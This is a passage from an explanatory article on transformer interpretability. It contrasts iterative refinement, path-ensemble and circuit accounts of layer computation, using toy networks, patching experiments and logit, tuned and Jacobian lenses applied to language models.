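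Influence is fairly concentrated, as the circuit account requires. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%. But a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so a diagram with five or six boxes greatly simplifies it.

A graph built for one prompt adds its error nodes back in, so it reproduces the original output exactly, but it may not work the same way as the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in its replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so short links in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

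The graphs also use the attention patterns from the original run without explaining them. For the Aunt Sally prompt, the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the predicted "Sally" but omits the previous-token head. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that explains attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adds this information to the graphs.

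### Do longer chains use more layers?

Csordás and colleagues found that longer chains of steps did not use more layers. An increase might be expected because the steps must happen in order. For example, a circuit that recalls a state and then its capital needs at least two. However, the study's depth score was based on each layer's effect on later tokens, so it would tend to miss steps the model carries out at the final position.

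Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, tested this with a more controlled task. They generated short family stories such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth". The model then had to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with a single token, "daughter". Each story had between 2 and 10 relationships to combine, and there were 100 test stories for each length. The pretrained models included GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters.

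They first applied the final unembedding to each layer's state at the last position. Family words became readable about two-thirds of the way through the network. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every story length. In several larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

This is only weak evidence of extra steps, because iterative refinement at different speeds would give the same curves without any circuit. If the correct answer starts 2 points behind its rival and gains 0.5 points per layer on an easy story, it takes the lead after four layers. If it gains only 0.25 points per layer on a hard story, it takes the lead after eight.

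Patching shows the dependencies more clearly. Curth and colleagues changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original residual-stream vector at one position and layer, using about 30 stories per setting. In longer stories, information about the relationship generally spread to other positions at earlier layers. On average, it also began to reach the last position earlier, but not in stories with a wider mix of relationships. The models used more layers to combine information in longer stories, mostly because they started earlier.

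The evidence was clearer after Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. They either updated all the weights or used LoRA on only the attention layers. LoRA trains small additions to the existing weights.

| Result after training | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to short stories readable earlier | No | Yes, especially in larger models |
| Longer stories use more layers to combine information | Yes | Yes, over more of the network |
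| Works on stories with 11–15 relationships | Yes | Performance drops |
| Keeps general language ability | Yes | No |

In both cases, the models began combining relationships at the names and other words in the middle of the story, before reaching the question. The fully trained models did this across all their layers, while the early layers of the LoRA models processed the text as usual. Curth and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model is limited in which layers it can use for longer chains because it needs to preserve its general language ability.

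The number of relationships in a story is also a poor measure of how many sequential steps the model needs. A model can combine ten relationships in pairs, reducing them to five, three, two and then one. That takes four rounds, compared with nine if it combines them one at a time, and a story with two relationships takes only one round. The depth a model uses could therefore grow slowly with the number of relationships even if a circuit solves the task. Factual recall leaves less room for this, because a model without a shortcut from Dallas to Austin has to find the state before it can look up the capital.

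### One step can take several layers

A cross-layer transcoder can make work repeated across layers look like a single step. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues compared the cross-layer transcoder with separate transcoders for each layer. The per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features in successive layers, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but it may hide part of the mechanism. In the per-layer version, "Copenhagen" features activated a "Denmark" feature, and the two concepts then kept strengthening each other.

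Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, studied a task for which the best possible algorithm is known. They generated 16-token sentences from an artificial grammar with four levels, where each symbol expands into two symbols at the level below. The best algorithm for predicting the next token is belief propagation, which works up from the observed tokens, estimating the hidden symbols at each level, and then back down to the missing token. This takes seven steps in a fixed order. The estimate from the first step isn't needed until the sixth, so the residual stream has to preserve it until then.

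Doshi and colleagues built a theoretical network with one layer for each of seven steps and compared it with trained 8-layer transformers. In both, sentences with the same meaning in two artificial languages had the most similar representations in the middle layers. Adding layers to the transformer stretched this pattern over the greater depth, so the same seven steps could occupy 8 layers or many more.

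This comparison is indirect, because other algorithms could produce a similar pattern. For this grammar, a five-step shortcut can replace the downward pass with a single final update. Trained models resembled the shorter or the longer version depending on how much training data they had and how often sentences mixed the two languages. With too little data, a model doesn't learn the upper levels of the grammar and needs fewer steps, so some layers would be unused.

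*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) provides more direct evidence that later layers depend on earlier ones. Raj and Reddy trained small transformers to infer a hidden vector from examples in the prompt. The vector encodes a path down a binary tree with eight levels. It has one coordinate for each of the tree's 255 branching points, but only the eight on the path are non-zero. The sign of each non-zero coordinate gives the next turn, and the magnitudes shrink further down the tree, so each correct turn adds a finer detail.

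A model that extracts one number per layer can measure the coordinate at the top of the tree, use its sign to select the next coordinate, and so on down the path. A one-layer model has to fix all its measurements in advance. It can combine all the coordinates at a given level, but after six turns there are 64 of them, and the useful signal is eight times weaker relative to the noise. With the same total number of measurements, the multi-layer models had lower error than the one-layer models, though they did not match the theoretical step-by-step strategy. Depth gave no advantage when the hidden vector came from a Gaussian distribution, because the result of one measurement then doesn't affect which measurement is best next.

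To test this dependence, Raj and Reddy replaced the attention keys, which determine what each layer measures, with keys from a run with a different path. Replacing them from an early layer onwards caused large errors if the two paths separated near the top of the tree, because the later layers then measured coordinates that were zero for the current input. The errors disappeared if the paths were nearly the same or the replacement started at a late layer. The estimate improves from layer to layer, as iterative refinement predicts, but the process is also a circuit because each layer needs the specific result of the one before it.

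Raj and Reddy's models use one layer per step because each layer can pass on only one number. Ordinary transformers don't have this limit, so a circuit's steps don't have to match its layers one to one. One layer can carry out two steps, with attention fetching a country and the MLP supplying its capital, or six layers can jointly carry out one step. Suppose each of six layers adds 1 unit of "Texas" to the stream, and the capital step needs at least 4. Deleting any one of the six leaves 5 units and the same answer, even though the answer depends completely on "Texas". To break the circuit, a researcher would have to remove at least three of those layers at once, or remove the "Texas" direction itself.

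## Where the three accounts predict different results

The three accounts differ in how much a later update would change if an earlier one were different, so testing them requires changing an earlier update and measuring the effect on later ones. If six layers each write part of "Texas", deleting one may leave the answer unchanged. Refinement and a path ensemble predict the same thing, so an unchanged answer would not favour any of the accounts. The network's additive form doesn't distinguish them either, because it is part of all three.

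### Three networks with identical readings

Three toy networks show why readings alone are not enough. Each has ten layers, and a lens reads the margin of "Rome" over "Paris" after every layer. In all three, the margin after l layers is

m(l) = 5(1 − 0.8^l)

It starts at 0, passes through 1, 1.8 and 2.44, and ends at 4.46. Each update is 80% as large as the previous one. The networks differ only in the rule that produces the updates:

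| Network | Rule |
|---|---|
| Refining | Each layer adds 20% of the gap between the current margin and 5 |
| Ensemble | Each layer adds a preset number (1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on), whatever the current margin |
| Circuit | The same preset numbers, but layers 7 to 10 add theirs only if a separate gate value is above 0.5. Layer 3 sets the gate to 1, and the lens doesn't read it |

In an undisturbed run, the margins, the update sizes and the correlations between updates are the same in all three. A probe could find the gate in the circuit, but it would find the same value in an ensemble whose third layer wrote a 1 that no other layer used. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses a simple constructed network to show that integrated gradients, a common way of scoring importance, can also fail to distinguish two representations with different causal roles.

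Readings from more prompts would not show whether a network's later layers depend on earlier ones. In any network where they do, each layer could be replaced with one that calculates the same update directly from the prompt. The two networks would agree at every layer on every prompt, yet no layer in the replacement would use another's output. The replacement layers might have to be implausibly powerful, since the last one would do the work of all those before it. Limits on what one layer can compute are therefore a legitimate argument for a circuit, but the readings alone are not enough to make that argument.

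Correlations between updates have the same weakness. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers often write partly opposite vectors, but it took interventions to show that the later layer was responding to the earlier one.

### Changing the margin and the gate

Suppose a researcher lowers the margin by 1 after layer 5, from 3.3616 to 2.3616. In the refining network, this widens the gap to 5 from 1.6384 to 2.6384. Each of the five remaining layers leaves 80% of the gap, so the final margin is

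5 − 2.6384 × 0.8^5 ≈ 4.14

The loss has shrunk from 1 to 0.33. In the ensemble and circuit accounts, the last five updates still add 1.10, so the margin ends at 2.36 + 1.10 = 3.46 and the loss stays at 1.

This test can't distinguish the ensemble from the circuit, but changing the gate can, if the researcher knows where it is. Lowering the gate by 0.4 leaves it at 0.6, above the threshold, and the circuit's margin still ends at 4.46. Lowering it by 0.6 leaves it at 0.4, below the threshold, so layers 7 to 10 add nothing and the margin stays at 3.69, its value after layer 6.

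A Jacobian would not detect the gate, because at a gate value of 1, a tiny change to the gate has no effect on the final margin. To first order, the circuit is therefore an ensemble. A researcher who tries only one input size could also miss or underestimate a smooth gate. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026), which concerns a theory of consciousness, simulates a route with a steep but smooth gate. The route is weak for tiny disturbances and opens at intermediate ones. Its measured strength peaks at an input size of about 1.05 and is about a quarter lower at 2, because the route saturates.

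Thresholds in trained models may also depend on the stream. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports that the MLP gates it examines get their thresholds from a nearly constant direction in the stream, and that scaling this direction shifts all the thresholds at once. Someone who accidentally disturbed this direction might mistake hundreds of unrelated neurons for one circuit.

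Neuroscientists have also used contrasting interventions to separate rival explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) describes an experiment on mice preparing a movement. One hemisphere might have sustained the preparatory activity by itself, both might have sustained it redundantly, or each might have needed the other. The activity pattern recovered quickly after researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the delay preceding the movement ended. Together, these results suggested that the hemispheres were partly redundant and that either could restore the other.

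### Skipping a layer

Skipping layer 3 produces a different final value in each of the three toy networks. The refining network ends at 4.33 because nine layers refine the value instead of ten. The ensemble loses exactly that layer's 0.64 and ends at 3.82. The circuit ends at 3.05 because it loses the 0.64 and also the gate, without which the last four updates don't happen.

All three margins fall, so the fall by itself shows only that layer 3 matters. Hu and colleagues distinguish this kind of causal relevance from a component's causal role. A formula from Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, helps to identify the role. They define it for the score of the correct token, but it works for the margin too:

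self-repair = change in margin − change in the component's direct contribution

| Network | Change in margin | Change in direct contribution | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining | −0.13 | −0.64 | +0.51 |
| Ensemble | −0.64 | −0.64 | 0 |
| Circuit | −1.41 | −0.64 | −0.77 |

Rushing and Nanda call the negative case "downstream breakage", since the later components do worse without the earlier one.

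However, the final normalisation can produce a positive score without any response from later layers, so a positive score doesn't prove refinement. Suppose a component contributes 0.5 to a margin of 5, and removing it makes the final vector 5% shorter. Normalisation then scales the remaining 4.5 up to 4.74. The margin falls by only 0.26, as if other layers had repaired almost half the damage. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets roughly 30% of an attention head's direct contribution on average. They suggest holding the normalisation factor at its original value and not replacing the component's output with zeros, since that changes the vector's length most.

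A specific circuit can also look like repair. If one component adds 1 to the margin and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the margin falls by only 0.3. To distinguish this from refinement, a researcher can lower the margin in some other way. A refining network corrects the margin whatever lowered it, and pulls it back down if someone raises it, while the subtracting component responds only to what it reads.

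Csordás and colleagues skip a layer and measure the relative change in each later update. This measure also distinguishes the toy networks. Skipping any layer in the refining network increases every later update by 25%, while skipping a layer in the ensemble changes no later updates. In the circuit, skipping layer 3 changes the last four updates by 100% and leaves the other later updates unchanged. Skipping any other layer in the circuit has no effect on later updates.

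Csordás and colleagues also measured direct dependence, by subtracting one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer without letting the layers between them react. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses both this method and the ordinary skip. In the refining network, subtracting layer 5's update only from layer 10's input makes layer 10's update grow by 61%. An ordinary skip makes it grow by just 25%, because layers 6 to 9 have already compensated for part of the missing update. In the circuit, removing layer 3's output changes layer 7's update by 100% with either method.

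### Predictions for lenses, interventions and late changes

The toy networks are much simpler than a language model, but the same differences lead to predictions that researchers can test:

| Account | Does one lens work for all layers? | Does an intervention fade, persist or act as a threshold? | How does a late answer change come about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative refinement | Yes, wherever layers refine the same estimate | It fades as later layers correct the margin | Gradually, over several layers |
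| Path ensemble | Mostly, but it misses contributions still to come | It persists at about the same size | From many small votes |
| Circuit | Not necessarily, since it can miss intermediate results such as "Texas" | It acts as a threshold, with little effect until a needed value fails | From a few identifiable components |

The lens column provides the weakest evidence. One lens reads the margin perfectly in all three toy networks, so a lens that works doesn't rule out a circuit. A lens that fails is more informative. If separately trained decoders work on layers 15 and 20 but no single lens works on both, those layers do not hold one estimate in shared coordinates, which counts against refinement there. If a decoder could read the answer early and one later layer then moved it into the output direction, that layer would depend on what earlier ones had written, which would count against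 an ensemble. If replacing everything outside the answer direction halfway through the network left later updates unchanged, the test would show no sign of the intermediate results that a circuit needs.

These tests require limits on the decoder. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. It also reports perfect matches in language models with random weights. A researcher should therefore choose the type of map in advance, for example a linear one, and also try it on an untrained network.

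If an intervention reduces the margin and the loss persists or grows, that counts against refinement. Later layers could erase an added direction after it has already affected the answer, so the fading that *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports isn't enough to establish refinement. Adding a direction can also change the activation's length, which can confound the result. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by rotating the activation towards the chosen direction while keeping its length fixed.

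The ensemble account allows weak dependence, so later updates may change a little. Its supporters need to state beforehand how large a change would count against it. If they allow 5%, changes of 25% across many layers would refute it. The circuit's threshold prediction fails if the response on a single prompt grows in proportion to the disturbance at every size tested. Averaging over prompts can hide thresholds. Suppose ten prompts have gate values of 0.55, 0.65 and so on up to 1.45. Each extra 0.1 taken off the gate switches off one more prompt and lowers the average final margin by another 0.08, so the average appears to decline smoothly.

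The toy networks change their answer late if they start at −4 instead of 0 and the refining network aims for 1 instead of 5, with the updates unchanged. In all three, "Paris" leads through layer 7, "Rome" takes over at layer 8, and the final margin is 0.46. Skipping any single layer of the refining network still leaves "Rome" ahead, by 0.33. In the ensemble, skipping any one of the last six layers also leaves "Rome" ahead, but skipping one of the four larger early votes does not. In the circuit, switching off the gate leaves "Paris" ahead by 0.31. The component responsible for a late change can therefore be in layer 3, well before the change becomes visible.

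A single layer that moved the margin from −2 to 2 would be evidence against gradual refinement, but it wouldn't show that a circuit caused the change, because 100 heads in that layer could each have contributed 0.04. An ensemble would be a poor explanation if removing the same two or three components prevented the change across many prompts, and a circuit would be if no small set of components had that effect. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes early guesses that later layers refine, but all three toy networks could produce such a pattern.

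### Mixtures that can still fail

A real model may combine the accounts. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single regime fully explains the language models they studied, and Rezaei Balef and colleagues call the circuit and iterative inference hypotheses "non-competing". But someone could then explain every result after the fact by choosing whichever account fits that layer or task.

A mixture over depth avoids this if it names a boundary before the test. Suppose the claim is that layers 1 to 6 of a ten-layer model form a circuit and layers 7 to 10 refine the margin, each removing 20% of any error. A small loss of margin that doesn't disturb the circuit's gates should then pass through the first six layers unchanged and shrink in the last four:

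| Margin lowered after layer | Share of loss left under the mixture | Share left if every layer refines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A pure ensemble would give a value of 1 in every row. The mixture account fails if the early rows differ from each other. Moving the boundary to fit those rows is justified only if the new boundary also works on new prompts.

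When the mixture is over tasks or inputs, a researcher should predict which prompts will show repair before running the test. For example, Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can take over from each other when copying names, while induction heads don't seem to have such backups.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) measured how much such a mixture explains. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and compared hypotheses about which numbers it had added by a given layer. To test whether it had added the first two, they replaced the internal value for that sum with the value from another problem. For example, if they replace the value for 2 + 3 in 2 + 3 + 4 with the value for 5 + 1 from 5 + 1 + 7, the model should answer 6 + 4 = 10. Faithfulness is the share of such swaps that give the predicted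 answer.

Pîslar and colleagues assigned each input to one of several hypotheses, including a trivial one that the model has the total. The trivial hypothesis was always right but explained nothing about the steps, so they also report strength, the share of inputs assigned to a hypothesis about the steps. On a second task, in logic, one combination of hypotheses explained 75% of inputs with perfect faithfulness, while each of its parts explained at most half. At a faithfulness threshold of 80%, however, every hypothesis and combination explained all the inputs, so the results no longer distinguished between them.

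Their procedure sorts inputs using the results of the same swaps that measure faithfulness, and the logic task has only 64 possible inputs. For language models, it would be safer to learn a sorting rule, such as "two-step questions use a circuit", on some prompts and measure strength and faithfulness on others. The trivial hypothesis is that the layers jointly produce the answer. A mixture that assigns 90% of prompts to this hypothesis explains very little, even if it never makes a wrong prediction.

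More than one explanation may still pass the tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerated the candidate explanations of a network and found several circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several algorithms that passed every swap test. The toy circuit looks like an ensemble until someone lowers its gate by more than 0.5, so a finding that a network is an ensemble holds only for the locations and sizes of change that researchers have tested.

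## Reading predictions from intermediate layers

The three toy networks gave identical readings, so a lens could not distinguish them. Another difficulty with trained models is that different lenses can produce different top words for the same vector. After layer 20 of the Italy example, one lens might rank "Paris" first, another "Rome" and a third "country".

All three readings could be correct, because they measure different things. "Paris" might be what the model would output if it stopped at layer 20. "Rome" might be the final output, which a trained decoder can already predict from the vector. "Country" might be a concept that later layers use to compute the answer.

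### Three assumptions about the skipped layers

A lens replaces all the layers after layer l with something simpler:

| Lens | Scores read after layer l | How it treats the later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | W · Norm(h(l)) | They add nothing |
| Tuned lens | W · Norm(A(l)·h(l) + b(l)) | One matrix and one constant, fitted to the final predictions |
| Jacobian lens | W · Norm(M(l)·h(l)) | One matrix, their average first-order effect |

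The logit lens, introduced by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2020, applies the unembedding to the vector at an intermediate layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Ordinary training doesn't require these vectors to produce sensible predictions, but in GPT-2 the readings converged fairly steadily on the final prediction. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, which proposed the tuned lens, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found that the logit lens often fails in other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

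The logit lens also systematically favours some tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the model's own output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits for most layers. For comparison, the divergence between the averaged outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits. Such a bias can arise when the later layers' updates, which the logit lens leaves out, have a non-zero average.

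The tuned lens has a separate matrix A(l) and constant vector b(l) for each layer. Training adjusts only these to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's prediction. This removed most of the bias and improved predictions at every depth. The tuned lens therefore shows which final output is likely given a vector, using any information it can decode from that vector.

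Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Its matrix is

M(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′)/∂h(l, t)

where t is a token position and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers these positions in 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. M(l) spans all the layers from l to the end, unlike the layer Jacobian J(l), which covers only one. Because it includes later positions, it reflects what a vector disposes the model to say further on as well as next.

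A derivative describes small changes, but the lens multiplies the whole vector by M(l). For example, the function x² has a slope of 6 at x = 3, and multiplying that slope by 3 gives 18, not the function's value of 9. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) partly justifies this use of the derivative by connecting its average to the best linear readout. If activations were Gaussian, Stein's lemma would make the average slope of a function equal to the slope of its best linear fit. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, since a few of their coordinates are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

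### A rotation that misleads the logit lens

Take a stream of two numbers. The unembedding uses the first as the score for "Rome" and the second as the score for "Paris". After layer 20 the stream is (1, 3), and on every prompt the remaining layers rotate it a quarter turn clockwise. The matrix M for this rotation has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so

M · (1, 3) = (3, −1)

The logit lens decodes (1, 3) as "Paris", but the model outputs "Rome". The derivative of the rotation is M at every point, so the J-lens applies the exact correction and gives "Rome". The tuned lens can learn the same matrix. Here the apparent switch from "Paris" to "Rome" comes entirely from reading the vector in the wrong coordinates.

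Now suppose the remaining layers add (3, 0) to the stream on every prompt instead of rotating it. The final vector is (4, 3), and the model again outputs "Rome". The tuned lens learns the constant and predicts this correctly. The derivative of a constant is zero, so M is the identity and the J-lens gives "Paris". This doesn't match the output, but it is the answer that the vector at layer 20 favoured.

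Both lenses fail if the later layers rotate the stream 90 degrees clockwise on half of the prompts and 90 degrees anticlockwise on the other half. The two rotation matrices average to zero, so the J-lens outputs zero even though the vector determines the answer on every prompt. The tuned lens also applies a single matrix to all prompts, and no single matrix can do better here.

Ostrow and colleagues turn this into a general formula. For a direction v of length 1,

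‖M·v‖ = a(v) · ρτ(v) · ρc(v)

where a(v) is the average size of the response to a small change along v. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the response is across later tokens (ρτ) and across prompts (ρc). With the opposite rotations, a(v) is 1 but ρc(v) is 0. In four open models, the directions that the J-lens favoured scored higher than random ones on both kinds of consistency. The J-lens is therefore good at finding information that later layers treat in the same way everywhere. It can miss an intermediate result whose effect depends on the rest of the prompt, which a circuit may well contain.

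### How well a lens transfers between layers

If layers refine one estimate in shared coordinates, a tuned lens trained at one layer should also work at others. Belrose and colleagues measured the transfer penalty, which is the increase in prediction loss when a lens trained at one layer is applied to another. In Pythia 12B, the penalties were mostly low, especially between nearby layers.

The penalty for using a lens on a layer it wasn't trained on was higher when the two layers' activations had different covariances, meaning that the numbers in the stream varied together in different ways. The correlation between penalty and covariance similarity was −0.78. Two outlier dimensions appeared at layer 4 and dominated the covariance from then on. With these removed, similarity declined smoothly as layers got further apart, though the covariance often changed sharply at the final layer. The penalty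 also depended on the direction of transfer. A lens trained on layers with the outlier dimensions did worse on the earliest layers than a lens trained on the earliest layers did on later ones.

So neighbouring layers share approximately the same coordinates, but distant layers may not. If the coordinates turned by 3 degrees per layer, a lens for one layer would work almost perfectly on the next, but 30 layers later its directions would be at right angles to the correct ones. The low penalties are consistent with iterative refinement over short stretches of layers, but the skip connection could produce similar penalties under any of the three accounts.

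The tuned lens also depends partly on features that the model uses. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions with the most influence on the lens and ablated them in the model. Ablating these directions tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too.

### Finding the final token in the first layer

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) fitted maps like the tuned lens to eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the two 32-billion-parameter models, the map for layer 1 ranked the model's final prediction first among about 100,000 tokens at about 20% of positions. The logit lens recovered almost none of the final predictions until the last part of the network.

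Lombardo and colleagues conclude that predictive information is present from the earliest layers, in directions the unembedding doesn't read. But word-pair statistics could explain much of the 20%. For example, "States" often follows "United", and a linear map can learn to predict many such pairs from the current token alone. Comparing these results with those of a predictor given only the current token would show how much of the early success comes from something other than word-pair statistics.

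A fitted lens can do better by relying less on the vector. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens gave nearly the same readings as the logit lens once they removed the constant b(l). Its advantage in those layers came from a fixed preference for some tokens. Such a preference can't fully explain the result for Qwen and OLMo, because no constant guess would be right at a fifth of the positions in ordinary text.

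To see where in the stream each map found its information, Lombardo and colleagues took the directions that it corrected most strongly and compared them between neighbouring layers. The similarity rose, levelled off and then fell, which they used to divide the depth into three phases:

| Phase | Average share of depth | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|
| Seeding | 20% | Introduce candidate tokens |
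| Hoisting | 59% | Narrow down the candidates |
| Convergence | 21% | Write the winner in the direction the unembedding reads |

During the seeding phase, the share of positions where the fitted map ranked the final token first rose from 20% to 35%. Deeper models had a longer middle phase, but their other two phases were hardly any longer.

Predictions improve gradually over a long middle stretch of layers, as expected under iterative refinement, and extra layers seem to divide the improvement into finer steps. This pattern would also fit an ensemble in which extra layers supply more votes, and maps fitted to recorded activations can't distinguish the two explanations. The convergence phase explains why the logit lens starts working so late, because the model doesn't write its prediction in output coordinates until then.

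### Concepts the model uses without saying them

The lenses' outputs differ most when the model has to work out something it never mentions. Gurnee and colleagues tested them with a question about the colour of a planet that was described but not named. As depth increased, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only meaningless fragments in the first 58% of the depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onwards and never ranked "Mars" first.

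They then assembled six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that neither appeared in the prompt nor was the next token. A lens scored well if it ranked the concept near the top at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and for passages that evoke an unnamed idea, and larger for translation, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing from the evocative passages and the rhymes, where the next token is a full stop or a line break.

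The ranking reversed for next-token prediction. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. So the lens that best predicts the output is a poor guide to the steps that lead to it. On the two-step questions, ablating the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much as ablating the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses.

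Arithmetic gives the clearest sequence. Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires finding 21, then 42, then 49. All three numbers rose together in the J-lens rankings after the first third of the network. Then 21 reached the top at about 71% of the depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. In patching experiments, the numbers affected the computation at the same depths.

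This favours a circuit that calculates in steps, because 21 isn't a rough version of 49. If the layers were only refining one estimate of the answer, we would have no reason to expect the intermediate results to lead the predictions in the order of the calculation. The gradual rise of the numbers suggests that the layers may still refine each result within its step.

### Swapping concepts in lens coordinates

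A readout can't show whether later layers use a concept, so Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged one concept for another. Each token's J-lens direction is its row of W·M(l). To exchange "spider" and "ant", they put the two directions in the columns of a matrix V and computed

c = V⁺ · h

h′ = h + V · (c with its two entries swapped − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which gives the right coordinates even if the two directions aren't perpendicular. For example, suppose

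h = 3·v(spider) + 0.5·v(ant) + r

where r is perpendicular to both directions. After the swap, "spider" has a coordinate of 0.5 and "ant" has 3, and r is unchanged.

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" normally gives "8". After the swap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "6". On 50 two-step factual questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

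The swap might change the answer directly if the "spider" direction contains a little of "8". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of 17% of the depth. A two-step circuit requires this order.

In another test, the researchers built a vector for each intermediate without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They then split each vector into a combination of up to 25 J-lens directions, which usually explained 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-lens part gave the intended answer 61% of the time, while swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their normal values. So most of what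 a probe can detect about a concept may have little influence on this kind of answer.

The same swap can change the answers to different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to those for China. Like the earlier swap of "Texas" for "California", this result favours circuits over an ensemble, and here several circuits seem to read the same variable. The method was unreliable, though. Across 16 types of question, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens reading.

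A concept that the J-lens shows clearly may have no role in the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage or detect a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language and the author, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. It must have used another representation of the language for those two tasks.

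### Early noise and the switch to the next token

In Claude models, J-lens readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the depth, they show concepts that often persist across neighbouring tokens. In the last few layers, they switch to showing the next token. In a 32-layer model, the useful middle band would run from about layer 12 to layer 29.

In one example of this late switch, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens output was "orange", and sometimes "lemon", over a range of layers. In the final layers it switched to "edly", the rest of the word.

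The model didn't change its answer here, because "orange" was never its candidate for the next token. A stream can carry several kinds of content at once, and the J-lens ranks them all in one list. To detect a real late change of answer, we need to follow the margin between candidate answers instead of the top reading. The switch counts against the idea that the whole stream is one estimate of the next token, but part of the stream could still be refining such an estimate. The tuned lens often shows the eventual output much earlier, as it did with "red".

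All three lenses agree in the last few layers, where M(l) approaches the identity. This matches the convergence phase that Lombardo and colleagues found with fitted maps in other model families.

The early noise is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the early layers contain no concepts the model could put into words, or that the J-lens can't read them. Gurnee and colleagues leave this open, but an experiment that doesn't use a lens gives some evidence that the 38% boundary isn't an artefact. They replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This shows that processing changes around this depth, but not that earlier layers lack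 readable concepts.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues that the J-lens's failures can provide evidence about a model's architecture, because the lens is computed from the model's own derivatives rather than fitted to an objective. In early layers, however, the failures depend on how researchers calculate the backward pass, so the argument doesn't hold there.

### Cleaner readings from a changed backward pass

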